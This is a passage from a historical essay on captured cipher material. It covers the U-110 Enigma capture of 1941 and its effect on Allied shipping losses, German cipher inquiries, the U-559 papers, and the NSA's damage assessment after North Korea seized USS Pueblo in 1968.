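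Copeland goes further and judges that the submarine "was not of major significance to Hut 8". He points out that the codebreakers had already worked out the bigram tables, and that neither Alexander nor Patrick Mahon, another member of Hut 8, mentions the capture in his internal history. Their silence is good evidence about the general keys, because both men recorded what had got their section started, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the haul. Birch, whose staff translated and interpreted the messages, credited the submarine with the first readable officers' messages and U-boat short signals, and Erskine adds that the indicator book helped with Banburismus.

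Without the material from U-110, Hut 8 would probably have lost some of June's most sensitive messages or read them late. When it later broke officers' messages without captured keys, the work often took a week or more. Hut 8 would also have had to reconstruct the short signal book from context, and the indicator book, a list of 17,576 groups. Turing was facing that job with a new edition of the indicator book in December 1941 when papers from the *Geier* made it unnecessary.

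U-110's June keys were also a useful backup. Hinsley's plan might have failed, since the crew of the *München* could have thrown her June sheet into the sea. Hut 8 could then have read the June messages just as well with the copy from U-110, but the weather codebook would have been lost.

### The machine

Most popular accounts treat the Enigma machine as the most important item taken. The Oxford project's first account calls it the first fully functioning naval Enigma and the most significant item taken from the submarine. A second family's account, Their Finest Hour's *Capture of U-110 and Enigma machine* (2024), describes it as the first Enigma ever captured. Balme wrote in 1993 that "the fortuitous capture of the Enigma Cypher Machine" had saved Britain from losing the Battle of the Atlantic.

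The Enigma machine from U-110 may have been the first complete naval one in British hands. Birch's list cannot confirm this because it leaves out equipment. The codebreakers learned nothing new about the design from it, however. The navy's three-rotor model was identical to the army's and air force's apart from its extra rotors, and by August 1940 Bletchley had both the machine from the Poles and all eight rotors. For the next nine months, Hut 8 knew as much about the machine as it would have learned from U-110, but it read hardly any naval messages while they were fresh because it lacked keys and books.

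The one useful thing the machine could have provided was the settings for 9 May, which its rotors, rings and plugboard would have shown if the German operator had left it set up for that day. May was the month for which Hut 8 had no list of settings. Balme's report does not mention anyone writing down the machine's settings.

According to the second family account, the submarine also carried codebooks and settings valid for the next three months. Birch's list does not support this. It shows settings for April, which was over, and June, while the July settings came from the weather ship. Balme's article quotes the historian Ronald Lewin, who wrote that a U-boat normally sailed with about three months' settings and that those from U-110 ran to the end of June. The three months probably began when U-110 left port.

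### The fall in shipping losses

The Oxford project's account of the *Bulldog* signalman William Marchant puts a number on the benefit: Allied shipping losses fell from 432,000 tons in June 1941 to less than 80,000 by August. Balme's 1993 article has the longer series from which these figures seem to come, in thousands of tons:

| Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
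| 688 | 511 | 432 | 121 | 80 | 202 | 156 | 62 | 45 |

Shipping losses were falling before the June keys came into force. They dropped by 177,000 tons between April and May, when Hut 8 was struggling to solve Dolphin. In September they rose to two and a half times the August figure, although Hut 8 was still breaking the cipher.

June is also the wrong starting point, because it was the first month in which Hut 8 read Dolphin messages while they were still current, and the Admiralty acted on the results at once. Copeland reports that U-boats in the North Atlantic did not sight any convoys in the first 23 days of June. If 432,000 tons of shipping were still sunk that month, much of it must have been lost in ways that steering convoys around U-boats could not prevent. Some ships sailed alone, and others were lost in different waters or to different weapons. German aircraft, for example, had sunk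 202 merchant ships by the end of 1940, compared with 585 sunk by U-boats.

It is unclear which losses the figures count. Balme labels them British losses, but the same June total appears as Allied losses in the Marchant account. The series may also switch partway from losses of every kind to losses caused by U-boats alone, which would exaggerate the fall. October's total may cover only U-boat sinkings. Balme counts 32 ships sunk that month and sorts them by their distance from British air cover. At about 5,000 tons each, they would account for nearly all of the month's 156,000 tons, leaving very little for mines, surface ships or accidents elsewhere.

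The same October count suggests that gaps in air cover also contributed to the losses. Fourteen of the 32 ships sank in the "air gap" about 600 miles from Britain, which patrol aircraft did not reach, and twelve sank between 400 and 600 miles out, where patrols were intermittent. None sank within 400 miles. Aircraft forced U-boats to stay submerged, which made it hard for them to get into position to attack. Better air cover would have reduced losses even if Hut 8 had read no German messages.

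The decrypts probably still helped. Only about 20 U-boats were in the North Atlantic in the summer of 1941, according to Erskine, so the Admiralty had plenty of empty ocean to send convoys through once it knew where the U-boats were. Balme also credits the decrypts with the sinking of about fifteen German supply ships, some of which refuelled U-boats at sea. U-boats that could not refuel would have had to go home sooner.

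It is harder to say how much shipping this saved. Erskine mentions an estimate of 1.5 to 2 million tons for the second half of 1941 but calls it over-simplistic. A simple calculation gives a similar number. Six months of losses at June's rate would have come to about 2.6 million tons, and Balme's figures for July to December add up to about 0.67 million, or about 1.9 million less. But that difference also reflects everything else that changed after June, including air cover and any change in what the figures count. The calculation also assumes that losses would otherwise have stopped falling.

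Erskine estimates that rerouting saved hundreds of thousands of tons and many lives, which seems reasonable. This would have mattered a good deal, because Churchill's planners had told him at the beginning of June that imports for the rest of 1941 would fall well short of the minimum needed to feed the country.

The estimate covers all reading of Dolphin, which depended on the two weather ships in June and July and on Hut 8's own solutions from August. Nobody has worked out how many of those tons were due to U-110's papers alone, though King George VI is said to have called her capture the most important single event in the war at sea.

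## Keeping the capture secret, and the U-559 papers of 1942

The June keys from U-110 were useful only because the German navy did not replace them before the month began. It thought the submarine had sunk with its papers aboard. U-boats regularly failed to return, and the navy could not replace the whole fleet's keys, tables and codebooks each time. A captured key is therefore most useful while its owner thinks it was lost in an ordinary sinking.

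### Hiding the loss of U-110

The convoy had turned away after the first torpedoes and was soon out of sight, so nobody in the merchant ships saw the boarding. Baker-Cresswell supposed in his 3rd Escort Group report that the merchant crews had heard enough gunfire to think the submarine had sunk. The corvette *Aubretia* picked up the survivors, and her crew took them below at once. The officer who later questioned four survivors wrote in a Royal Navy report that they were sure the submarine had sunk before the British could reach it.

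The prisoners' beliefs mattered because prisoners could write home. In September 1943 a captured U-boat commander, Hans Werner Kraus, hid a coded warning in a letter. He wrote that the enemy had known his meeting point and that he suspected betrayal. OP-20-G, the US Navy codebreaking unit that followed such warnings, recorded this one in its history, *German Naval Communication Intelligence*.

U-110 sank under tow on the morning after its capture, and accounts differ on whether the British intended this. According to Pen & Sword Books' description of *The Secret Capture*, by the naval historian Stephen Roskill, they allowed it to sink. In some retellings the Admiralty ordered Baker-Cresswell to scuttle it. The reports from the time describe an accident. During his five hours aboard, Balme noticed that the submarine was slowly settling by the stern, as if a ballast tank were flooding. By seven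 the next morning the wind had risen to force 6, and Baker-Cresswell thought the heavy sea had made the earlier damage worse. In June the admiral commanding the Western Approaches wrote to the Admiralty of the submarine's "subsequent foundering". These papers were secret and openly described the capture, so their writers had little reason to disguise a scuttling.

The accident was still convenient, because a German submarine would have been hard to hide in an Icelandic harbour. Later that summer an inexperienced captain surrendered U-570 to a British aircraft, and an armed trawler brought it to Iceland. The Germans intercepted messages from both the aircraft and the trawler, and the British press reported the capture.

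The Admiralty wanted ships to seize codes and ciphers, but Erskine reports that its written order of 7 May 1942 stressed keeping any capture secret, if necessary by sinking the vessel. The capture of U-110 remained secret after the war. Roskill's official history of 1954 describes the escort "sinking U110". Balme says this was because the records did not mention the capture, while Pen & Sword Books says Roskill knowingly followed the official line. According to Balme, a German newspaper editor told Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the U-boat fleet, about the capture near the end of Dönitz's life, and Dönitz refused to believe it.

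### Changing keys by code word

The German navy had a quick way to change its keys after a suspected loss, called *Stichwort* ("code word"), and the instructions for it were among the U-110 papers. When operators received the code word, they added numbers to the rotor order, ring settings and plugboard connections on their printed lists. They derived these numbers from a further key that varied. Ships already at sea could therefore change their settings without waiting for new lists.

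The number of possible changes was very small. Suppose the list gave rotors II, V and VIII and the operator had to add two to each. He would use IV, VII and II, counting on from VIII to I. According to Erskine, a rule like this has only eight possible results for the rotors, and only 26 for the plugboard if the operator moves every letter the same distance along the alphabet. Once the codebreakers knew that a *Stichwort* was in force, they had 208 combinations to test. For a completely new key they would have faced 336 rotor orders and about 150 trillion plugboard arrangements.

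The procedure was therefore weakest in the situation it was meant for. The navy would use it when an enemy might have the month's list, but an enemy with the list already had the settings the operators were modifying. The navy made the procedure more complicated as the war went on, but Erskine says it still gave the codebreakers no trouble.

If the Germans had become suspicious about U-110 and only sent out the code word, Hut 8 would probably have lost little of June's traffic. It would have lost much more if they had printed new keys and books for everyone, but they were unlikely to do that without good reason to think the British had the old ones.

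### The German inquiry of October 1941

Dönitz relied on radio to gather his U-boats around a convoy, and in the late summer of 1941 he noticed convoys getting past his patrol lines. In early September he asked the naval war staff whether the British were reading his messages. The staff assured him on the 19th that this "does not come into question", but began an investigation. On the 28th he learned that a British submarine had surprised U-67 and U-111 at a refuelling rendezvous in the Cape Verde Islands. He told the staff that either the enemy had broken the ciphers or there was a traitor.

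He was right about the ciphers. Hut 8 no longer had captured keys, but it was reading U-boat messages about 41 hours after transmission in September and 26 hours after in October. These figures come from the Naval Submarine League, an American association that has published a digest of the historian Timothy Mulligan's article on the inquiry. The war staff reported on 24 October. It had taken four cases and looked for the likeliest source of British knowledge in each:

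| Evidence | The staff's explanation |
|---|---|
| A British message of 6 September described U-boats in southern waters while they were still on their way there | The three U-boats had radioed their positions west of Spain, and one had sunk a Dutch tanker |
| A British submarine appeared at the Cape Verde rendezvous | The British would have sent more than one submarine to a trap, so it was probably checking likely refuelling places |
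| The British had captured the supply ship *Gedania* and U-570, perhaps with their Enigma machines | Both crews had had time to destroy the most important books |
| A British order of 17 September routed ships around St Paul Rocks in the Atlantic as if the British knew where the U-boats were | Sightings, air reconnaissance, direction-finding and good staff work could account for it |

These explanations were reasonable. British direction-finding was very good, and Allied agents were active in occupied Europe, where their radio traffic increased whenever a German warship passed through the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. But the staff needed a different explanation for almost every case, and a broken cipher would have explained them all. The staff even noticed that U-111 had named the bay in a radio message when arranging the Cape Verde meeting, and complained in the same passage that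 too many naval offices had access to U-boat messages.

The staff argued that even with captured papers, an enemy who lacked any one main part of the system could read messages only by laborious trial and error, "with little probability of success". This fairly described Hut 8's position in 1940, but by October 1941 Hut 8 had bombes, the current bigram tables and months of German messages to take cribs from. The staff also examined the wrong losses, leaving out U-110 and the weather ships *München* and *Lauenburg*, which the navy presumed lost at sea, according to Cipher Machines and Cryptology's *Enigma and the U-boat War*.

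The Germans had already seen evidence that an enemy could break Enigma without capturing keys. Meyer recounts in *Der Fall WICHER*, an article for the NSA, that in 1939 the Germans found decrypts showing that the Poles had been reading Enigma messages. Documents and interrogations did not reveal how. The Germans changed the indicator system and the plugboard settings, then stopped investigating.

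The people who judged the navy's ciphers also belonged to the communications service responsible for them, which probably made them reluctant to find a fault. In December Dönitz passed on word from a "special source" that U-570's crew had destroyed its cipher material. Mulligan suggests that the news came from prisoners' coded letters, but does not rule out that British intelligence planted it.

Still, the inquiry did some good. The navy was already introducing a separate key, Triton, for the Atlantic U-boats, and the staff thought the loss of U-570 made the change more urgent. Only eight commands and six U-boat flotillas had access to Triton. The aim was to reduce the risk of betrayal, but the change also protected the U-boats against captures like those of 1941, because trawlers and weather ships would no longer carry their keys.

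### The blackout of 1942

Some U-boats were using a separate key, Triton, which the British called Shark, by 5 October 1941. Erskine dates the codebreaking blackout from 1 February 1942, almost four months later, and two other changes had come in by then. The Naval Submarine League digest therefore gives Triton too much credit when it says the key defeated Allied codebreakers for the next year.

On 20 January the navy replaced the weather codebook that the *München* had supplied, and Hut 8 lost the cribs it had been getting from German weather broadcasts. On 1 February, the Atlantic U-boats began using a new Enigma, the M4. It had a thinner reflector, which made room for a fourth rotor called Beta. This rotor did not turn while the operator typed, but he could set it to any of 26 positions.

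Hut 8 had worked out the wiring of the new machine's two new parts at the end of 1941, before the U-boats began relying on them, but finding its keys took far more work than before. According to Cipher Machines and Cryptology, Bletchley's three-rotor bombes could find a three-rotor key in less than a day but needed more than 20 days for a four-rotor one. Banburismus would have needed about 7,800 messages a day, 26 times the 300 that were just enough for the older machine, and no key used on the M4 carried nearly that many.

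In 1941 the British had solved a similar problem by planning captures. In 1942, Erskine writes, they apparently decided against a special operation to seize Shark material because they might lose access to Dolphin, which Hut 8 could still read. The two keys shared some features, including the indicator book, so an obvious raid for cipher papers might have led the Germans to tighten both. The British would also have had to target a U-boat or a guarded headquarters, since the small ships no longer carried the right keys.

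The decision is hard to judge. The blackout came during a period of heavy shipping losses, and a capture in the spring could have shortened it by months. But the capture would have had to stay secret from the Germans, and a planned attack on a U-boat might easily have failed in front of witnesses. The British instead allowed for unplanned captures. The Admiralty's order of May 1942 still required ships to take any cipher material they could.

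### The papers from U-559

On 30 October 1942, British warships forced U-559 to the surface north-east of Port Said after a long attack. Lieutenant Anthony Fasson, Able Seaman Colin Grazier and a sixteen-year-old canteen assistant, Tommy Brown, brought out its secret books. Fasson and Grazier were still trying to recover equipment when the submarine suddenly sank, and both drowned.

Erskine thinks they were almost certainly after the four-rotor Enigma. Hut 8 had already worked out its wiring and did not need one. But even after that success, an Admiralty order had told the fleet to make every effort to capture an Enigma. Erskine can't explain the order. Perhaps the people who wrote it did not know that Hut 8 had the wiring, because so few were allowed to know.

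Cipher Machines and Cryptology includes key sheets in the haul, but Birch's list of captured documents has none. His list has the second edition of the weather codebook, the short signal book and two books of call signs. For some reason the documents took 25 days to reach Hut 8, arriving on 24 November. Hut 8 broke into Shark 19 days later, on 13 December, so faster delivery might have ended the blackout in November.

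The weather book gave Hut 8 its cribs back. The U-boats' weather reports had to be readable on three-rotor machines, so operators enciphered them with the M4's fourth rotor in a neutral position, which made it work like a three-rotor machine. An ordinary bombe could therefore find the day's rotor order and plugboard settings from a weather report. The codebreakers then had to try only the 26 positions of the fourth rotor to read the rest of the day's messages.

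On 10 March 1943 the Germans introduced a third edition of the weather book. Hut 8 warned the Admiralty that it might be unable to read Shark for months, but it was reading it again within nine days because the short signal book from U-559 was still valid. If direction-finding stations had located a U-boat as it sent a short signal, and the Admiralty knew that a convoy was nearby, the codebreakers could guess much of the report and look up the code groups in the book. U-615 sent one of these signals on 16 March, and Hut 8 solved that day's key on the 18th.

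Relying mostly on such cribs, Hut 8 solved Shark for 90 of the 112 days from 10 March to 30 June. These solutions were less valuable than the captured keys of June 1941, because some came a week or more late, and the codebreakers did not solve certain days of 1943 until 1945. But the German navy had replaced only one of the two books from U-559, which had sunk the previous October, and the book still in use let Hut 8 read Shark for several more months.

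By then the British were also looking for a second version of the fourth rotor, Gamma, and its reflector, which they knew the Germans had. A committee at Bletchley favoured raiding a German radio station at Gabès in Tunisia and also suggested sending divers down to a sunken U-boat. The Germans introduced both parts on 1 July, and Hut 8 solved none of that month's Shark until the 19th, when it found the key for the 16th and used that key to work out the new wiring.

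British forces had already captured the rotor and reflector in North Africa, but had not sent them home because they thought Bletchley had all the rotors it needed.

### German suspicions in 1943 and 1944

In February 1943 Dönitz, now commander of the whole navy, suspected the ciphers again, and the war staff again declared them safe. In April his codebreakers read an Allied report that placed five U-boats in an area where he had been resupplying them. He noted that no U-boat had used its radio there for several days, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. This should have counted heavily against direction-finding, the staff's usual explanation. A few days later Dönitz dismissed his head of communications, partly for other reasons, and promoted the man's chief of staff, Ludwig Stummel. Stummel maintained that repeated investigations had shown Enigma to be unbreakable.

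The Allies, by contrast, examined their own convoy cipher after heavy losses in March 1943, decided that the Germans were reading it and revised it in June. They had an advantage because they could look for signs of the leak in the U-boat messages they were decrypting. The German navy told its staff to disguise intelligence that came from decrypts, but OP-20-G found that they did not always do so.

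The most serious German alarm came in March 1944, after the Allies sank two supply ships, the *Charlotte Schliemann* and the *Brake*, in the Indian Ocean within a month. The captain of U-532, which had been refuelling from the *Brake* just before she sank, radioed that the enemy had presumably compromised the supply rendezvous systematically. Within two days the German navy was sending emergency settings based on crew members' names, which only particular U-boats could work out. It used them to move rendezvous and to distribute a new code-word procedure for Enigma.

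These measures would have helped if the enemy had seized a key list or made a prisoner talk, but they did little to stop codebreakers. The inquiry that followed concluded that the Allies could have found the supply ships by direction-finding and analysis of German radio traffic. This explanation was easier to believe because Allied forces did not turn up at every rendezvous. OP-20-G counted 48 major rendezvous between September 1943 and March 1944, and the U-boats reported Allied forces at 21.

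An American mistake during the alarm nearly gave the Germans better evidence. They decrypted a report that gave U-843's position very accurately. The Americans had taken the position from one of the U-boat's own messages. Its captain told headquarters that, as far as he knew, no Allied ship or aircraft had seen him. But he had used his radio six days before the report, so direction-finding could also explain how the Americans knew his position.

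By June 1944 the German navy was equipping U-boats with individual ciphers, which OP-20-G thought were another precaution against physical capture. U-boats used them increasingly from late December. The ciphers made codebreaking much harder, because breaking a single U-boat's cipher took as much work as breaking a new month of ordinary Enigma traffic. The Allies solved only two of them, in April 1945, after the Germans had also sent some of the same messages in the regular cipher.

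## The seizure of USS Pueblo, 1968

The United States knew at once when North Korea seized its intelligence ship USS *Pueblo* on 23 January 1968, whereas the German navy never learned during the war that anyone had boarded U-110. The day after the seizure, the United States told its forces to stop using the ship's main cipher keys, but it took another eleven months to find out how much had been aboard.

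The NSA's *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment*, finished in March 1969 after the crew had come home, distinguished two losses. One was in communications security (COMSEC), the equipment, keys and rules that protect one's own messages. The agency thought the captured machines posed a minimal threat to American communications. The other was in signals intelligence (SIGINT), and the agency knew of no comparable loss in the history of American codebreaking.

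### The mission and the seizure

The *Pueblo* left Sasebo, Japan, on 10 January for her first intelligence patrol. The Pacific Fleet wanted her to watch naval activity near four North Korean ports, locate coastal radars and observe Soviet warships in the Tsushima Strait. It also wanted to know how Communist forces would react to an undisguised intelligence ship near their coasts.

A ship had some advantages for this work because North Korean units used low-powered VHF radios, which a receiver could pick up only from nearby, and because a ship could listen for days where an aircraft had a few hours. *Lessons from the Capture of the USS Pueblo* (Mobley, 2015), a review of NSA files for the CIA's journal, describes the ship's receivers as the most advanced the United States had. A detachment from the Naval Security Group, the Navy's signals intelligence service, operated them in a restricted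 compartment called the research room.

Some people at the NSA thought the mission was riskier than the Navy did. A junior analyst there drafted a strong warning and recommended cancelling the patrol. His superiors weakened the draft, and the message sent on 29 December listed earlier North Korean attacks without using the word "warning".

The *Pueblo* kept radio silence from 12 to 22 January. Shortly before noon on the 23rd, a North Korean submarine chaser approached her off the port of Wonsan, followed by three torpedo boats and two fighter aircraft. The U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association's *USS PUEBLO Assault* places her in international waters, 15.8 miles from the nearest land. The North Koreans opened fire, mortally wounding one sailor, then boarded her. They held the other 82 men until 23 December.

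The detachment had two Korean linguists, but their Korean was too rusty to follow fast radio talk. According to Mobley, the NSA believed that qualified linguists would have realised twenty minutes before the first shots that the patrol boats were manoeuvring to fire.

### Twenty to forty minutes

The order to prepare for emergency destruction came fairly early, but the crew did not begin destroying classified material until the North Koreans started shooting. They could have used the extra time. The NSA estimated that the destruction lasted 20 to 40 minutes and found it confused and badly organised.

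The men tried to burn documents in two or three waste cans, but smoke filled the compartment and they had to move the cans outside. They packed other papers into weighted bags to throw overboard. When they ran out of those, they used laundry bags and mattress covers. Only one bag from the detachment's rooms went into the sea. They tore up some of the rest and left the pieces on the deck. The NSA estimated that North Korea had obtained between 50 and 80 per cent of the classified documents. It could not be more exact because it did not know how much of the torn paper the North Koreans had pieced together.

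Up to eleven men were trying to smash the equipment in the research room, with few axes and sledgehammers and little space to swing them. They battered the front panels of the receivers, jamming the receivers in their racks, and then could not pull them out when they realised that the insides were hardly damaged. Only about 5 per cent of the equipment was beyond repair, and even that may have made little difference, because the North Koreans also found spare parts and maintenance manuals.

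The crew did more damage to the cipher machines, according to the NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment*, a longer technical report. They broke up the rotors of the oldest machine and knocked components off the circuit boards of the newer ones, but left most of the pieces on the floor. One man was still pulling boards out of the last machine after the North Koreans boarded, and threw them at the wall because he could not find a hammer. Two of the spare-parts kits were left untouched because they were under the desk where an operator was keeping the radio link to Japan open. The agency thought it highly probable that North Korea could assemble at least one working example of each of the three newer models.

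Most of the ship's keys and codebooks were in a safe outside the officers' wardroom, and the emergency plan did not assign anyone to destroy them. The man responsible for the safe took about ten minutes to reach it. Sailors who had never handled cipher material helped him burn and tear up the contents until gunfire wounded several of them. Hardly anyone resumed the work in the roughly half an hour before the North Koreans boarded the ship.

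He later said that he had personally burned all the key lists. Others described burning white envelopes, which the NSA took to be key lists, well after he had supposedly finished. The ship had carried 22 lists, and nobody could tell how many were gone. It had also carried 36 books of key cards, of which the crew could account for two and perhaps part of a third. The NSA therefore had to presume that North Korea had everything. It could positively count only three cipher documents as destroyed, which men in the radio room had lashed to a toolbox and thrown overboard.

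The crewmen who burned keys may have kept some of them from the North Koreans, but this helped the United States almost not at all. The NSA could not tell which keys had survived, so it had to treat them all as compromised.

### The machines and the current keys

The ship carried ten cipher machines of four types:

| Machine | Number | Purpose | What others might already have known |
|---|---|---|---|
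| KL-47 | 1 | A rotor machine for encrypting a message before sending it | The Soviet Union almost certainly knew the design |
| KW-7 | 2 | Encrypted teletype text as the operator sent it | Eight had gone missing in Southeast Asia |
| KWR-37 | 3 | Decrypted the Navy's broadcasts to its ships | Thirteen allied countries had the system, with no reported compromise |
| KG-14 | 4 | Worked with the KWR-37 to decrypt further broadcast channels | Three allies had it, with no reported compromise |

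The NSA had planned for such a loss in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. Its director, General Marshall Carter, told a congressional committee in March 1969 that the agency's designers assumed an enemy would obtain the equipment. Message security depended on keys that changed at least every 24 hours. The NSA's *Post Incident Reviews and Damage Assessment*, a chapter of an internal history, records his testimony and the advice of the head of communications security that the loss required no emergency change of machines.

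A captured machine could save its captor a great deal of work even without a key. The NSA thought it would have taken the Soviet Union years to work out the design of the KG-14, the newest type, from intercepted messages alone. Once Soviet codebreakers knew the design, they could use any key card they obtained to read the messages it protected, as long as they had recorded them.

Before the patrol, the commander of US naval forces in Japan told the ship to leave various cipher systems ashore because of the risk. He let it keep its four KG-14s, the newest design aboard, but it left their current keys and operating instructions behind. Without the keys, the ship could not use the KG-14s to receive anything, so it had no reason to carry them.

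The keys for January, February and March 1968 were a more urgent problem, but the United States could replace them. On 24 January, it ordered everyone who held the January keys for the KL-47, KW-7 and KWR-37 to stop using them. It issued new keys for the following months. Replacing some minor battlefield codes took until 1 March, and until then users had instructions to send as little in them as possible.

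This response was far better than the German navy's in 1914 or 1941. The captured February and March keys for the main machines were never used to encrypt a message, so North Korea could not read anything with them. The January keys exposed whatever American forces had sent in those systems from 1 to 24 January. They made little difference for the main intelligence broadcast, because the ship also carried decrypted copies of the broadcast's messages from 5 to 23 January.

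The ship also carried eleven general publications about cipher material. They described which commands shared which keys, when each key came into force, where the Navy stored its reserves and how it sent them out. The NSA did not think the publications could directly harm its ciphers, but it expected enemies to use them to plan how to steal keys. It considered a successful theft unlikely, not knowing that an American sailor, John Walker, had begun supplying keys to the Soviet Union in 1967.

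### The keys for November and December

In January 1968 the NSA presumed that the *Pueblo* had no cipher keys from before that month. Navy rules required the custodian to destroy each month's keys by the 15th of the next month, so he should have destroyed December's at least eight days before the capture. The Navy normally sent a list authorising the destruction, but the post office returned the *Pueblo*'s list undelivered. The rules required him to destroy the keys even if the list did not arrive. Crewmen revealed in debriefings after their release that the keys had still been aboard when the ship was captured.

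As with the *Krebs* keys in 1941, an enemy could use them on any old messages he had recorded. The NSA estimated how many messages American forces had sent using the captured keys:

| System | November 1967 | December 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence broadcast (KW-37) | 13,000–14,000 | 13,000–14,000 |
| Eight fleet broadcasts (KW-37) | 65,000 | Not exposed |
| Eight fleet broadcasts (KG-14) | 21,000 | Not exposed |
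| KL-47 key lists | 3,344 | 780 |
| KW-7 key lists | Not counted | Not counted |

That makes about 117,000 messages, excluding those sent on the KW-7. The Navy had no figures for that machine, but it described the message volume as high for most of the exposed lists, including one used for top secret intelligence.

The loss of the four idle KG-14s now looked more damaging. Their current keys were ashore, but November's were still aboard the *Pueblo*. An enemy who had recorded that month's broadcasts could read the 21,000 messages using the captured keys and what he learned from the machines, but only if he also had the KW-37 transmissions that controlled the KG-14 channels.

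North Korea probably could not have used the captured keys to read recorded traffic on its own. The NSA doubted that North Korea had the equipment to intercept and store so much traffic, but thought that the Soviet Union did. The Soviet Union would still have needed the keys from North Korea and accurately timed recordings. The timing presumably mattered because the machines generated their key as a continuous stream, and a codebreaker had to match each part of a recording to the right part of the stream. The broadcast machines also used a second setting, held on an insert board in the card reader. The crew had pounded the boards with a hammer, but the NSA thought the wiring could be reconstructed from the pieces.

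One cipher system aboard the *Pueblo*, the one-time pad, could not be used to decrypt earlier messages. A one-time pad is a booklet of key, and the user destroys each page after using it, so the captured pads held only unused pages.

An owner who loses keys can at least reread the messages those keys protected and work out which secrets to treat as known. Nobody did this in January 1968 because everyone assumed that the custodian had followed the rules. Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director, explained in the agency's *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage* (1969) that by the time the crew revealed that the custodian had not, the United States had destroyed much of the broadcast traffic and could no longer assess the damage. If the Soviet Union had kept recordings, it could have had a more complete file of American messages than the United States did.

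The surplus material also made destruction harder, because the crew had to get rid of months of unnecessary paper. The NSA thought that if the ship had carried only authorised cipher material and the crew had practised destroying it, the damage to American ciphers would have been negligible.

### What the intelligence papers gave away

The papers about American eavesdropping were harder to make safe. The ship carried about 397 SIGINT documents, more than fifty of them about North Korea. They included reconstructions of North Korean call-sign systems, diagrams of radio networks, and notes on which communications systems belonged to which ships, aircraft or units.

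A call sign is the name a station uses on the air, and armies change theirs to hide which unit is speaking. A North Korean signals officer who found his system of changes worked out in an American document would know that it no longer hid his units. A network diagram would show him which headquarters and outstations the Americans had identified. He could then change the exposed call signs and networks first.

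The ship also carried some 90 collection requirements from the Defense Intelligence Agency, covering North Korea, China and the Soviet Union. Mobley later counted 126. Each listed what the agency's analysts wanted collectors to find out about a target and gave background, including earlier successes. A captor could learn from them what the Americans had already found out and what they still wanted to know.

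The NSA regarded each working position as compromised, even though the individual receivers were not secret, because the position's combination of equipment, together with its assignment, revealed which signals the operators were looking for.

The largest collection was the *Pueblo*'s copy of everything the Navy had broadcast from 5 to 23 January in its continuous transmission of operational intelligence to forces in the western Pacific. It had little to do with the ship's own mission. At the usual rate of 13,000 to 14,000 messages a month, nineteen days would have produced about 8,400. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the end of the crisis reports a total close to this, with 7,000 to 8,000 messages analysed by a joint intelligence team.

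The NSA relied mainly on about 3,500 of them to assess the damage to its intelligence work against North Vietnam. They showed how analysts drew conclusions from the pattern of enemy transmissions, what American aircraft, ships and ground stations had managed to intercept, and how commanders used the results in combat. Although the Pueblo had been sent to listen to North Korea, its capture therefore also exposed American eavesdropping in the Vietnam War in detail.

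The broadcast was so revealing partly because the Navy used it to send technical data for interception sites along with finished reports and operational intelligence. The joint team found that a captor could learn from this material where many of the sites were, who worked there and what they covered. Many reports also described how the Americans had obtained their information, which the NSA later judged unnecessary for the recipients. For example, a ship's captain could use a report that a unit had moved just as well without knowing how the Americans had learned of the move.

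The NSA feared that all this could lead North Korea, China, North Vietnam and the Soviet Union to make costly changes to their communications over the next ten years. The agency thought this depended on the North Koreans translating, understanding and sharing the papers. It had no firm evidence that they had shared anything, but thought it reasonable to assume that they had or would.

Ten years is much longer than the few weeks it took to replace the American keys. A country that learns its call signs are readable might change them in months, but it needs years to develop better cipher machines, supply them to its forces and train people to use them. After each change, American codebreakers might have to start again on signals they had understood.

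The captured cipher machines could also contribute to this second loss. The KG-14 had extensive alarm circuits, which Soviet designers had neglected until recently. Copying them might make Soviet messages harder to read. The NSA also expected North Korea to use what it had learned to build more sophisticated cipher machines within a few years. Tordella concluded that the greatest potential harm from losing American cipher equipment was that the United States might no longer be able to read foreign messages, since its own could not be read without the keys.

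This was a reasonable concern, but captors do not always copy what they capture. The Soviet Union had probably known the KL-47's design for years, but the NSA had seen no sign of its principles in Soviet machines.

### Eleven months of questioning

The North Koreans also held the men who had worked with the captured papers, and beat and interrogated them. They interrogated some of the technicians as many as twenty times, for hours each time.

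Because the *Pueblo* was the crew's home base, it also carried their personnel records, training materials and workbooks from earlier postings. The interrogators used these to find out where a man had served and what he had studied, then pressed him on those subjects. They learned things that were not in the captured documents, especially about other interception stations around the world.

The questioning about cipher machines was more technical. The NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* describes an electronics expert whom one prisoner called "sharp". When another prisoner began explaining basic electronic theory, the expert interrupted to say he already knew it. He questioned the maintenance technicians about how each machine generated its key and what individual circuits did.

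One technician tried to mislead his questioners by drawing a simplified diagram of the KW-7 with errors. His first interrogators missed the errors, but the expert later pointed them out and told him to draw a better diagram. When the technician claimed to have forgotten how the key generator worked, the expert produced the relevant page of the captured manual and asked him to explain the symbols.

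The operators added little to what the North Koreans could learn from the captured material, because their instructions were simple and had probably been captured too. The NSA thought the maintenance technicians had been much more useful, saving the North Koreans an estimated three to six months of analysis. A competent team could eventually have worked out everything the technicians revealed by studying the machines and manuals. The technicians had much less to offer on equipment the ship did not carry. The interrogators had a list of such machines, but stopped pressing a man for details once they believed he did not know them.

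The prisoners' accounts of SIGINT did more lasting harm. Many disclosures were small, but the North Koreans could combine what several men said on one subject. They could also have a prisoner explain a captured document, then use the document to judge whether he was cooperating. They made the men write confessions, some of which contained detailed intelligence and were never made public. They may also have eavesdropped on conversations between prisoners.

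The Americans could reconstruct the interrogations only from what the crew remembered. The crew's debriefing ran from 26 December 1968 to 10 January 1969 and covered long interrogations spread over eleven months. The NSA accepted that it would never have a complete record.

North Korea publicised some of the secret intelligence documents it had captured, but not the cipher material. The debriefing showed that, apart from some equipment diagrams, it hid the cipher material even from the prisoners. The NSA took this as a sign that the North Koreans knew the material's value and wanted to conceal how much they had. North Korea had little to lose by publishing proof of American eavesdropping, but revealing which keys it held would only have encouraged the Americans to reread their old traffic.

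### The forecast and what followed

American estimates of the damage grew as the evidence came in. The NSA sent the government's intelligence board a first assessment in May 1968, while the crew were still prisoners. In February 1969, after the debriefings, NSA director Marshall Carter wrote to the deputy secretary of defense that the loss would probably match the worst case in that assessment. About two weeks later, he told the deputy secretary it might be even greater.

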